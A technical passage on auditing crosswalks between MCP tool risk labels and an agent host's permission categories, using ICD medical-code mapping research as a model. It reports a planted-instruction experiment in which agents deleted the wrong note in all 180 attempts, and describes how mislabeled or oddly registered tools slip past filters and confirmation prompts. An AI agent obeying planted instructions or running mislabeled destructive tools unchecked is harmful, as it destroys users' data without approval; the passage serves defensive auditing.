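In the ten-tool example, the crosswalk has two halves. The first lists the label that an accurate server author would give a tool in each permission category, and the second lists the category that the host assigns to each label. Suppose the host's developer fills in the second half by choosing, for each label, the category with the most calls in the week described earlier, which had 200 public reads, 4 private reads, 20 creations, 5 emails and 1 payment.

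| Label | Categories that carry it | Category the host assigns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading public data, reading private data | Reading public data | Allow |
| Additive write | Creating, sending, paying | Creating | Allow |
| Destructive | Deleting | Deleting | Never |

These are the decisions of the most lenient rule, under which four of the ten tools run without the check they need.

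### Counting the entries

The simplest audit checks whether each term has one target, several or none. In the finished table, each of the three labels maps to one category and each of the six categories maps to one label. The crosswalk counts as 100% one-to-one in both directions because the developer had already removed the alternative targets, but it still leaves four permission gaps.

Counting the candidates in the second column is more informative. Only "destructive" has a single candidate, while "read-only" has two and "additive write" has three. It also helps to count the categories the host never assigns. Private reading, sending and paying don't appear in the third column, so the user's rules for these three categories, half the total, can never take effect.

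Medical mappings show the same weakness. In an example from CMS, ICD-10-CM has separate codes for lacerations of the right and left renal arteries, but both map to one ICD-9-CM code for renal artery injury. Counting from new to old gives two one-to-one entries, even though the mapping loses which side was injured. Niyirora's figures imply that in 2015 at least three quarters of ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes had only one candidate in ICD-9-CM. But the National Center for Health Statistics marks most entries in the official files as approximate, so many of those single candidates must have differed in meaning from the new codes.

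Ahmed, Nouredanesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies in *Mapping different versions of the international classification of diseases* and warn that a high share of one-to-one matches may not mean a map is good, though people often assume it does. Twelve of the studies either excluded codes that had no counterpart or didn't report what happened to them. Excluding these codes makes a map look more complete than it is. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the share of one-to-many and no-match codes and the criteria they used to handle them.

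Even a full count can't show an effect that both vocabularies omit. For example, a tool that changes who may open a shared folder fits none of the six categories. Neither vocabulary has a term for that effect, so the crosswalk has no row to count as a no-match.

### Checking for the strictest decision

In the second audit, the auditor lists every candidate category for a label, looks up the policy's decision for each one, and compares the strictest decision with what the host does. The decisions for the "read-only" candidates include both "allow" and "ask", so the host should ask, but it allows the action. "Additive write" fails in the same way, and "destructive" passes.

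A host that refuses every call would also pass, so the auditor should record where the host is stricter than a candidate requires. Changing both failed decisions to "ask" closes the gaps but adds the needless prompts described earlier.

The result also depends on a complete list of candidates, and a list taken from only one direction of a crosswalk may be incomplete. In the official mappings between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, for example, the forward file (old to new) contains 23,330 pairs of diagnosis codes and the backward file 78,034, but only 18,484 pairs are in both (Fung and Richesson, 2015, *The ICD-10 Transition*). The backward file lacks about a fifth of the forward pairs, and the forward file lacks more than three quarters of the backward pairs.

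Fung, Richesson and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition*, tested how much this matters. They took 32 lists of old codes that researchers had used to find patients for three clinical trials, on chronic pain, colorectal cancer screening and suicide prevention. Each list had between 3 and 161 codes, and together they contained 536 different codes. Fung and colleagues translated every list in four ways, and clinical experts judged which of the resulting new codes were valid.

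| Method | Where the new codes come from | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple forward | The forward file | Below 0.67 |
| Forward-backward | Both files | 0.67 |
| Secondary | Both files, plus the counterparts of other old codes linked to the same new codes | 0.62 |
| Tertiary | The same, followed one step further | 0.60 |

Using both files improved precision and recall compared with the forward file alone. Following more links found more valid codes but also more wrong ones. The differences among the last three methods were too small to be statistically reliable, so the evidence for using both files is stronger than the evidence against following more links. Every method did worse on loosely defined conditions such as chronic pain than on clearly defined ones such as colorectal cancer, and Fung and colleagues conclude that all four need some human validation.

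An auditor can pool the two halves of a permission crosswalk in the same way. Suppose the host's developer, thinking of weather lookups, listed only "reading public data" as a candidate for "read-only", but the other half still links "reading private data" to that label. Pooling the halves restores the missing candidate and changes the strictest decision from "allow" to "ask".

Following the links further can make the host too strict. Some server authors label sending as destructive because nobody can unsend an email. If the crosswalk includes that link, a chain runs from "additive write" to sending, then to "destructive", then to deleting. An auditor who counts deleting as a candidate for "additive write" will conclude that the host should refuse to create folders.

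### The round trip

The third audit maps each permission category to its risk label, then maps that label back to a category. A change in category matters if the policy makes different decisions for the original and final categories.

| Starting category | Label | Returns as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | Read-only | Reading public data | Allow, unchanged |
| Reading private data | Read-only | Reading public data | Ask becomes allow |
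| Creating | Additive write | Creating | Allow, unchanged |
| Sending | Additive write | Creating | Ask becomes allow |
| Paying | Additive write | Creating | Ask becomes allow |
| Deleting | Destructive | Deleting | Never, unchanged |

Three of the six categories end up with a weaker decision after they are converted to coarse labels and back. These three contain the four tools that the lenient rule gets wrong. For example, `send_email` is converted to "additive write" and, when converted back, is treated as though it created a folder.

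The auditor has to compare decisions as well as category names, because a category can change without creating a gap. If the host assigned "sending" to every additive write, paying would come back as sending, but the user would still see a prompt. Creating would also come back as sending, and the user would see an unnecessary prompt.

A round-trip test must start from the finer vocabulary. If it starts from the coarse labels, "additive write" maps to "creating" and back to "additive write", and the other two labels also return unchanged, so a developer who tested only that direction would find nothing wrong. Despite its name, the forward-backward method of Fung and colleagues pools the entries of two files and doesn't check whether a code maps back to itself.

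Picking the most common target is a realistic way to build a crosswalk. CMS produced its Reimbursement Mappings because organizations outside Medicare had asked for a standard one-to-one table. Where a new code had several old counterparts, CMS chose between them partly by how often hospitals recorded each one. CMS didn't use the table for its own payments and converted its systems to the new codes instead.

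### Looking for new inclusions

The fourth audit applies the conservativity principle from ontology matching. It needs the relation between the two terms in each row, such as "same as" or "kind of", and any inclusions that already exist within each vocabulary. Software combines these and lists every new inclusion they imply between permission categories.

None of the six categories in the example includes another. If one half of the crosswalk correctly records sending as a kind of additive write, but the host's half records "additive write" as the same as "creating", the two rows together make sending a kind of creating. Paying also becomes a kind of creating, and private reading becomes a kind of public reading. These three new inclusions involve the same categories that failed the round trip.

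If the file has no column for the relation, software may read every row as "same as". It would then treat creating, sending and paying as identical, so permission for any one of these three writing categories would cover the other two. It would also treat the two kinds of reading as identical. Counting each direction separately, this adds eight inclusions.

This audit can miss an error if it receives only part of the crosswalk. The host's half, for example, has three rows, one for each label, and these create no new inclusions by themselves. A developer could also remove the warnings by changing "same as" to "related" in the file's relation column, but the host would still treat emails as creations if its code ignores that column.

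Medical mapping projects rarely use such logical checks. Of the 25 studies Ahmed and colleagues reviewed, one used reasoning software to refine its mappings, while most relied on experts and existing mapping files.

### Ranking labels by ambiguity and harm

Developers may not be able to split every ambiguous label at once, so the fifth audit ranks them. One simple score multiplies a label's remaining uncertainty, in bits of entropy, by the harm of its worst candidate. With the earlier weights, an unapproved private read counts as 5 points and an unapproved payment as 20. "Read-only" then scores 1 × 5 = 5, "additive write" scores 1.5 × 20 = 30, and "destructive" scores zero because it has only one candidate. The developer should therefore split "additive write" first.

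A label can score high without causing any errors. In the alternative set of labels described earlier, "sensitive" covers private reading, sending and paying. It leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty and includes payments, so it also scores 30. But the policy requires a prompt for all three categories, so the host doesn't need to distinguish them. Before ranking the labels, the auditor should remove every label whose candidate categories all need the same decision.

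Scoring each label separately is better than averaging over the vocabulary, because a few broad labels can account for most of the ambiguity. In an example from the National Center for Health Statistics, five ICD-9-CM codes for stress fractures each name a particular site, such as the pelvis, while a sixth covers every other bone in the body. An average over the six codes would hide how imprecise the sixth is.

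The order may also depend on the formula. Niyirora ranked groups of diagnosis codes by the number of valid translations and by the character measure. The two rankings' agreement, on a scale where 1 means the same order, was 0.85 for translations from old to new codes but only 0.57 from new to old. If two reasonable scores put different labels first, the developer should examine both labels.

A label with a single candidate goes to the bottom of the list even if that candidate is wrong.

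### A wrong table that passes

Suppose server authors replace the three labels with six finer ones, one for each permission category, including "add" for tools that create something and "remove" for tools that delete something. The person who fills in the crosswalk accidentally swaps these two.

| Category | Label in the crosswalk | Returns as | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | Public lookup | Reading public data | Public lookup |
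| Reading private data | Private lookup | Reading private data | Private lookup |
| Creating | Remove | Creating | Add |
| Sending | Send | Sending | Send |
| Paying | Pay | Paying | Pay |
| Deleting | Add | Deleting | Remove |

The crosswalk wrongly translates "creating" into "remove" and "remove" into "creating". Yet all six categories come back unchanged when they are translated into labels and back. When the mail server offers `delete_email` with the accurate label "remove", the host classifies it as creating and runs it without a confirmation prompt, although the policy forbids deletion. The host also refuses to create folders.

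The other four audits also detect no problem. Every entry is one-to-one, no category is missing, and there are no new inclusions. Each label has one candidate, so there is no ambiguity to rank and the host's decision is also the strictest available. The audits check whether the crosswalk is complete and consistent with itself and the policy, and a consistent swap affects neither its completeness nor its consistency.

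This kind of error is easy to make if a developer writes one half of the crosswalk and generates the other by reversing it. The halves will then agree whatever mistakes the first one contains. Two people who fill in the halves separately from the written definitions are unlikely to make the same swap, so a swap by one of them would show up in the round trip. They could still share a misunderstanding, for example if both assume that a label such as "non-destructive" means the user can undo the action.

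### Standards for map quality

*Health informatics — Terminology resource map quality measures and requirements (MapQual)* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a standard for judging maps between medical vocabularies. It replaced an ISO technical specification, *Health Informatics — Terminology resource map quality measures (MapQual)* (2019). Both list 17 "determinants" of quality. Some concern the match between the vocabularies and the equivalence of individual entries, while others cover how people build and maintain the map, including its documented purpose, validation, process for reaching consensus, and staff.

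The 2019 version gives each determinant a number, and lower numbers mean better quality. Two vocabularies score 0 for structure if they organize their subject in the same way and 4 if they don't. A second scale measures how much their subjects overlap.

| Score | Overlap between the vocabularies |
|---|---|
| 0 | They cover the same subject |
| 1 | One covers everything in the other, and more |
| 2 | Each may cover things the other doesn't |
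| 3 | They have nothing in common |

MCP's hints and the mailbox policy would probably score 4 for structure, because the hints mostly describe how a tool behaves and the policy describes consequences for the user. They would score 2 for overlap, because only the hints cover whether a call is safe to repeat and only the policy covers payments. ISO notes that some vocabularies differ too much to map usefully, and that an organization may have to consider adopting a new vocabulary instead. For a host, that could mean asking server authors to declare permission categories directly.

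The quality a map needs depends on its use. The standard treats direct patient care separately from administration, finance and service planning, and warns that a map built for one purpose may not suit another. A permission check is closer to patient care, because its errors don't cancel out. The 2019 version also defines "priority map content" as the entries that matter most for a given use because of their frequency or impact. For permissions, a rarely used payment label could qualify on impact alone.

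A good process doesn't guarantee correct entries. A team could document the crosswalk's purpose, employ qualified staff and follow a maintenance schedule, and still swap "add" and "remove".

### Recording versions and rerunning the checks

A crosswalk can become wrong even if nobody edits it, because the vocabularies on either side may change. ISO calls the difference between the release dates of the two vocabularies and the map "map currency". The last version of the official ICD mappings came out in 2018, according to Nikiema and colleagues, but *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* used them as the correct answers for a test with the 2022 release of ICD-10-CM. A mapping file from 2018 has no entries for codes added later.

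Recording versions makes differences between them visible. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025), which specifies the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM, carries a date, a version number and a release status. A permission crosswalk should similarly record the MCP revision, the list of permission categories and the date of the last audit. It should also record whose definitions of the hints it follows, since Microsoft, OpenAI and the MCP specification differ on some of them.

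Version numbers don't catch every change, because a company can edit the definition of a label on its website without renaming the label. The developer can therefore store a fingerprint of each definition, which is a short code computed from the text. The code changes whenever the text does. If a fingerprint or version no longer matches, the host can ask for approval before every call that depends on the affected entries until someone reruns the audits.

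Suppose the user splits "sending" into "sending to colleagues", which the agent may do freely, and "sending to outsiders", which it may never do. The old crosswalk has no entry for either category, so a new count shows two no-matches. The developer adds both as candidates for "additive write". The strictest decision for that label then changes from "ask" to "never", so the host would have to refuse even to create a folder. Adding the missing rows is not enough because the label is too coarse for the new policy, and rerunning the count alone would not reveal this.

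A change in the policy's decisions also requires repeating the strictest-decision check and the round trip, even if both vocabularies stay the same. Because there are so few labels and categories, software can repeat the audits each time the host starts. The audits will not detect the change if a server's developer adds a delete function to an existing tool without changing its label.

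## Audits that compare the crosswalk with what tools do

The host filed `delete_email` under "creating", a mistake that anyone who watched the tool run would notice. The five audits of the crosswalk itself can't reveal it because they don't examine any tools. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as the tool's code, a test run or the judgment of someone who hasn't seen the tool's label.

### Classifying the same cases twice

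In dual coding, people classify the same cases independently in both systems. For example, a medical coder reads a patient's record and assigns one code from the old system and one from the new. An auditor then runs the old code through the crosswalk and checks whether the result matches the new code the coder chose.

Researchers rarely have records that were coded twice. Only three of the 25 mapping studies that Ahmed and colleagues reviewed used them, which the reviewers attribute to the extra work and cost of double coding. Several of the other studies checked whether disease rates stayed steady when the codes changed.

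The three studies used different measures, according to the review's *Supplementary Appendices*. Xu and colleagues (2022) mapped ICD-10-CM to ICD-11 and reported 80.2% precision and 70.4% recall, so about one in five of the codes their method produced was wrong, and it missed about three in ten of the correct ones.

Fenton and colleagues (2014) calculated comparability factors, which compare how many cases of a condition the old and new codes record. A factor of 100 means that both record the same number. The factors ranged from 16.2 to 118.0 depending on the condition, and at 16.2 the new codes record about 16 cases for every 100 under the old ones. CDC's *Health, United States* makes the same comparison for causes of death, dividing the number of deaths that ICD-10 assigns to a cause by the number that ICD-9 assigns to it. The ratio is 1.2555 for a group of kidney diseases and 0.9527 for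 motor vehicle injuries, so ICD-10 assigns about 26% more deaths to the first and 5% fewer to the second.

The third study, *ICD-10-CM Crosswalks in the primary care setting* (Turer, Zuckowsky and colleagues, 2015), compared the official mappings with diagnoses that professional coders had coded in both the old and new systems. According to Ahmed and colleagues, most of the mappings were reproducible, and the mismatches reflected differences in how coders interpreted a case and in how the two systems arrange their codes. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the crosswalk is wrong, and an auditor should first measure how often two coders disagree with each other.

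### Dual coding for agent tools

In this kind of audit of a permission crosswalk, two people who can't see the labels work out what each tool in a sample does and assign its permission categories. They need the option to answer that no category fits. Software separately runs each tool's label through the host's crosswalk, and the auditor compares the two sets of categories and the decisions they lead to. Yan's test on 120 tools was similar, but its labelers worked from the tools' descriptions.

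The next table shows the method applied to the ten-tool example, using the crosswalk that assigns each label its most common category. Recall is the share of a category's tools that the crosswalk puts in that category.

| Category | Tools by effect | Tools by crosswalk | Comparability factor | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | 2 | 4 | 200 | 100% |
| Reading private data | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
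| Creating | 2 | 4 | 200 | 100% |
| Sending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Paying | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Deleting | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100% |

The comparability factors reveal the problem here, but they would not reveal the swap of "add" and "remove". That crosswalk puts two deletion tools under "creating" and two creation tools under "deleting". Each category still contains two tools, so both factors are 100, even though recall for both categories is zero. An auditor of permissions therefore has to compare the tools one by one.

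Finding out what a tool does can be difficult. Of the 400 local servers that Afsar tried to start, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials and two were no longer available. Leaving out the servers that need credentials would probably skew an audit, because many of them connect to somebody's account, where tools can read private data and make payments. To include these servers, the auditor needs test accounts with invented data.

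Reading the code avoids some of these problems, but the code of a remote server may not be public. In Afsar's August 2026 census of the official registry, 49.7% of the 24,135 servers were available only remotely. Even when the developer publishes the code, the auditor has to trust that the remote server runs the same version.

### Comparing descriptions with code

People can read the code of a few dozen tools, but registries contain tens of thousands. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* automates the comparison with a program called DCIChecker. For each tool written in Python, DCIChecker collects the name, input schema and description that a model would see. It also collects the tool's main function, the functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network.

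The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answers two questions about each tool, whether its description and code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model gets a third prompt to weigh the two explanations and decide.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. The researchers tested each version on 400 real tools that people had checked by hand.

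| Question to the model | Real inconsistencies found | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Are they consistent? | 47.2% | 4.1% |
| Are they inconsistent? | 100% | 21.2% |
| Both, with a third prompt to settle disagreements | 97.5% | 4.0% |

An auditor who used only the first question would have missed more than half of the problems. The full method classified 387 of the 400 tools correctly (96.75%). The best of the four general security scanners in the comparison flagged only 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools.

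DCIChecker examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools (9.93%) across 775 servers (35.0%). Among the 17,030 tools that had a usable description to compare, the share was 11.2%.

The true number is probably higher, because the 97.5% comes from a test set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools, while unflagged tools are far more common outside it. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the test set (2.5%) were inconsistent. If the same rate applies to all 15,123 unflagged tools, DCIChecker missed about 378 inconsistent ones. If 4% of its 1,907 alarms were false, it correctly found about 1,831. Its recall on the whole collection would then be 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%, and 13% of the tools with usable descriptions would be inconsistent. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses, and a recall anywhere from about 68% to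 94% would fit the data.

Many of these inconsistencies have little to do with permissions. The most common type (35.4%) is a description that overstates what the code can do, which usually just makes a task fail. About a quarter (24.8%) mainly involve side effects that the description leaves out. For example, one tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Other types can also be dangerous. According to its description, a tool for a currency exchange asked for the user's approval before submitting an order, but its code submitted the order directly. A host that relied on that description and skipped its own prompt would let the agent trade without anyone's approval.

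The 9.93% figure is about descriptions, so it doesn't estimate how many risk labels are false. A tool can have an accurate description and a false `readOnlyHint`, or the reverse. `search_emails` could pass both comparisons and still have a label that is too coarse for the mailbox policy. Description errors matter most for hosts that infer permission categories from descriptions, as Yan's mapper does. A developer could audit labels by giving the same kind of program the four hints instead of the description, but would first have to choose a definition of "destructive".

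### Auditing the auditor

If language models classify the tools, someone has to check the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* is a useful example because it checked its tool labels in several ways, each of which could reveal a different kind of error.

Two models from different companies independently labeled each tool from its source code, and a third model settled their disagreements by rereading the code. The first two agreed on destructiveness for 89% of the tools, but some of that agreement could have been luck, since labeling at random in the same proportions would have produced about 63% agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.70 out of a possible 1 on destructiveness and 0.93 on the kind of confirmation a tool had, which is usually explicit in the code.

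Because models can agree and still share a mistake, two people also checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about confirmation in 58 cases. The models had called some reversible or harmless actions destructive, and the researchers calculate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

They then created cases with known answers. They copied 23 repositories and edited the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools. Some edits were hard to spot, such as moving the step that skips confirmation into a separate helper function. They left four other tools unchanged and wrote 30 small artificial servers. Both models correctly classified the confirmation in all 54 cases.

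That perfect score applies to confirmation, which was already the easier judgment. The edits didn't test whether the models could recognize a destructive action, a judgment in which the human check had found errors. The most useful edits for a permission audit would change a tool's effects. For example, the auditor could add a hidden upload to a search tool, or a deletion to a tool that archives messages, and see whether the coders notice.

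### Why checking flagged tools is not enough

An audit can miss most destructive tools if people review only those flagged by a simple program. *When Neither Side Confirms* used a filter that looked for a destructive label, a word like "delete" or "send" in the tool's name, a warning in its description, or a confirmation step in its code. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, the filter missed 83% of the destructive ones.

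| Destructive tools in the 40 repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Found and flagged | 54 |
| Found but not flagged | 134 |
| Not found at all | 131 |
| Total | 319 |

The filter flagged only 17% of the destructive tools. Even an error-free review of the flagged tools would reveal only false alarms, not the destructive tools that the filter missed. The filter often missed tools because developers had registered them in unusual ways, for example by generating them from a table.

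Of the 265 tools that the filter missed, 193 (73%) had neither a destructive label nor any confirmation, compared with 38% of the flagged destructive tools in one of the study's estimates. One would expect this difference from a filter that relies on labels and confirmation steps. A deletion tool called `tidy_up` and labeled read-only lacks the alarming name and accurate label that make a tool easy to find, so it could get past both the filter and the host's prompt.

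An audit should therefore include a random sample of unflagged tools, drawn from a complete list. The researchers drew their sample from 40 repositories, but the missed tools came from only 17 of them, so a few repositories could have distorted the result. They checked this by leaving out one repository at a time, and the estimated share of destructive tools without server-side confirmation stayed between 87% and 91%.

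### How many tools to check

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of tools and finds no errors. If a share p of all tools has an error, the probability that n randomly chosen tools all look fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Afsar used this calculation for servers that label only some of their tools. He found none among 194 servers, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.53%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same result.

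| Random cases checked, none with an error | Error rate the audit can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 194 | 1.53% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 1.53% upper bound calls for caution because the four partly labeled servers in Afsar's earlier run made up 1.9% of the total.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but tools on the same server usually aren't. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools, and tools on one server tended to have the same type of problem. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tools per server and ρ is how strongly they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 10 tools from each of 30 servers and ρ = 0.5, the 300 tools provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. An audit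 that found no errors could then rule out only error rates above about 5.3%, not 1%. It is therefore better to spread the sample across more servers, with fewer tools from each.

### Rare tools that can do serious harm

Random sampling works badly for rare categories. If 1% of tools make payments, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Even if the crosswalk handles all three correctly, it could still be wrong about 63% of all payment tools.

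The auditor can check a larger share of the tools that could do the most harm, then adjust the overall estimate to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a host can reach 10,000 tools, and a filter marks 100 of them as likely to pay or delete. The auditor checks 50 of those and 200 of the other 9,900.

| Group | Tools | Checked | Errors found | Tools each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
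| Likely to pay or delete | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All others | 9,900 | 200 | 4 | 49.5 | 198 |

Dividing the 14 errors by the 250 checks would give an error rate of 5.6%. Weighting each error by the number of tools it represents gives 218 errors among 10,000 tools, or about 2.2%. The auditor should report the 20% error rate among likely payment and deletion tools separately, because it does not show up in the overall average.

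*When Neither Side Confirms* applies this method to real servers. Its sample includes the 200 most popular repositories and 800 of the other 17,354, so each of the 800 represents about 22 repositories. The researchers coded all 62 tools that the filter had provisionally classified as asking the user for approval, a rare group, but only 122 of the 760 it had classified as having neither a confirmation nor a destructive label.

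Large weights make an estimate less certain. In the full listing of 40 repositories, each of the 30 from outside the most popular group represents about 580 others, so one careless developer among those 30 can change the result considerably. If the auditor in the example found a mislabeled payment tool among the 200 ordinary ones, it would count as about 50. That would be a reason to improve the filter and check more of the ordinary group.

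### Watching for sudden shifts

Once a crosswalk is in use, its output can also reveal errors. Mainor, Morden and colleagues (2018), in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, looked for sudden changes in the diagnoses of Medicare hospital patients when the United States switched to ICD-10-CM in October 2015. For each condition, they compared the last quarter of 2015 with the last quarter of 2014, then subtracted the average change between the same quarters of earlier years so that an existing trend wouldn't look like an effect of the new codes.

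One published set of definitions produced a 20% jump in asthma. Clinicians on the team found three codes that fitted chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another lung disease, better than asthma. Removing those codes eliminated the jump, and the publisher later removed them too. This was the only jump for which the clinicians found a cause that could be fixed by moving codes between conditions.

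A host's developer can audit the crosswalk by tracking the share of calls that falls into each permission category. If the share classified as private reading drops from 2% to 0.5% on the day the crosswalk changes, the new version may be putting private reads in the wrong category. The developer can also run the old and new versions on the same logged calls and inspect every call whose decision differs. This separates the effect of the crosswalk from changes in how people use the agent. It works only if the log includes each tool's name, original labels and arguments, because the assigned categories alone lack the detail needed to reclassify a call.

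Monitoring misses private reads that a host has allowed since its first day, because they cause no shift, and a single wrong payment, because it is too rare to change a percentage noticeably. It also finds errors only after calls have run, unless the developer replays old calls before releasing the new table.

### Rechecking tools after they change

An audit result can become outdated when a server's developer changes a tool. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked entries in the official MCP registry using 120 snapshots taken over 88.6 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers had a change to their registry entry, and 3.3% had a new description.

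The same servers tend to change repeatedly, and three quarters never changed during the study. The daily rate therefore overstates how many change in a month. About 1.47% of entries changed on a typical day, which would add up to 35.8% in a month if different servers changed each day, three times the real figure.

Rechecking the servers that have changed most often is a poor way to find changed descriptions. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Past changes help predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had changed their description before, so the ranking is little help in choosing among the rest. It also can't include servers that haven't been published yet, and new arrivals accounted for about half of the servers with changed descriptions.

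Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of the description with each audit result, rechecking whenever the description changes, and also checking every entry regularly. In the last month of the study, about 39 descriptions changed per day. Checking all of the registry's roughly 19,000 servers every week would take about 2,700 checks per day.

The fingerprint also shows whether an existing result still applies. In Bharti's own scanner, 747 of 18,543 results (4.0%) referred to outdated descriptions. About half of these results were outdated from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Rechecking more often against the old copy wouldn't help, so the scanner now rejects data more than 24 hours old.

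These measurements cover only registry entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters. They don't show how often the tools' own descriptions, labels or code change. A host can fingerprint the tool list it receives from a server, including the hints, and ask for approval before it uses a tool whose entry has changed. But if the developer of a remote server adds a deletion step to `archive_email` without changing its entry, the fingerprint stays the same. Someone has to retest the tool's behavior to detect that change, ideally more often for tools that handle private data or money.

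### Testing different calls and whole tasks

A single test call isn't enough for a tool whose effect depends on its arguments. An auditor who tries `api_request` only with GET will conclude that it only reads records. The code may show which other arguments to try. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* includes a real case of a tool that is described as running database queries "safely" but executes any command it receives, including those that change data.

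Finding dangerous combinations of tools requires tests of whole tasks. In its experiment on planted instructions, *When Neither Side Confirms* gave agents a complete task on a test server and checked the server's log for deletions. When the server declared the deletion tool destructive but required no confirmation, all 180 attempts to delete the wrong note succeeded. An audit of each tool separately would have found nothing wrong. Whole-task tests can reveal dangerous combinations but can't rule out others, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools.

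### Which audit finds which gap

The table below combines these audits with the five from the previous section. If a cell names a field ("agent tools", "medical codes" or "ontologies"), researchers have used the audit in that field to find that kind of problem or a close equivalent. "Reasoning" means the audit should find the problem because of how it works, but such evidence is lacking. A dash means the audit would normally miss the problem.

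Some of the evidence is indirect. Evidence that comparing labels with code can reveal false labels comes mainly from descriptions, and evidence for fingerprints comes from registry entries. For dual coding, the evidence from agent tools is Yan's comparison, in which people worked from descriptions. The last column refers to changes in the tools, not in the vocabularies or the policy.

| Audit | Coarse label | False label | No-match | Wrong relation | Call-dependent effect | Tool combination | Later change |
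|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting entries | Medical codes | – | Medical codes | – | – | – | – |
| Strictest decision | Reasoning | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Round trip | Medical codes | – | Reasoning | – | – | – | – |
| New inclusions | Reasoning | – | – | Ontologies | – | – | – |
| Ranking by ambiguity and harm | Medical codes (ambiguity only) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dual coding of a sample | Medical codes, agent tools | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, if coders consider several calls | – | – |
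| Comparing labels or descriptions with code | – | Agent tools | Reasoning | – | Agent tools | – | – |
| Testing whole tasks | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Agent tools | – |
| Monitoring for sudden shifts | Reasoning | – | Reasoning | Medical codes | – | – | Reasoning, if the label also changes |
| Fingerprints and rechecks | – | – | – | – | – | – | Agent tools, if the text also changes |
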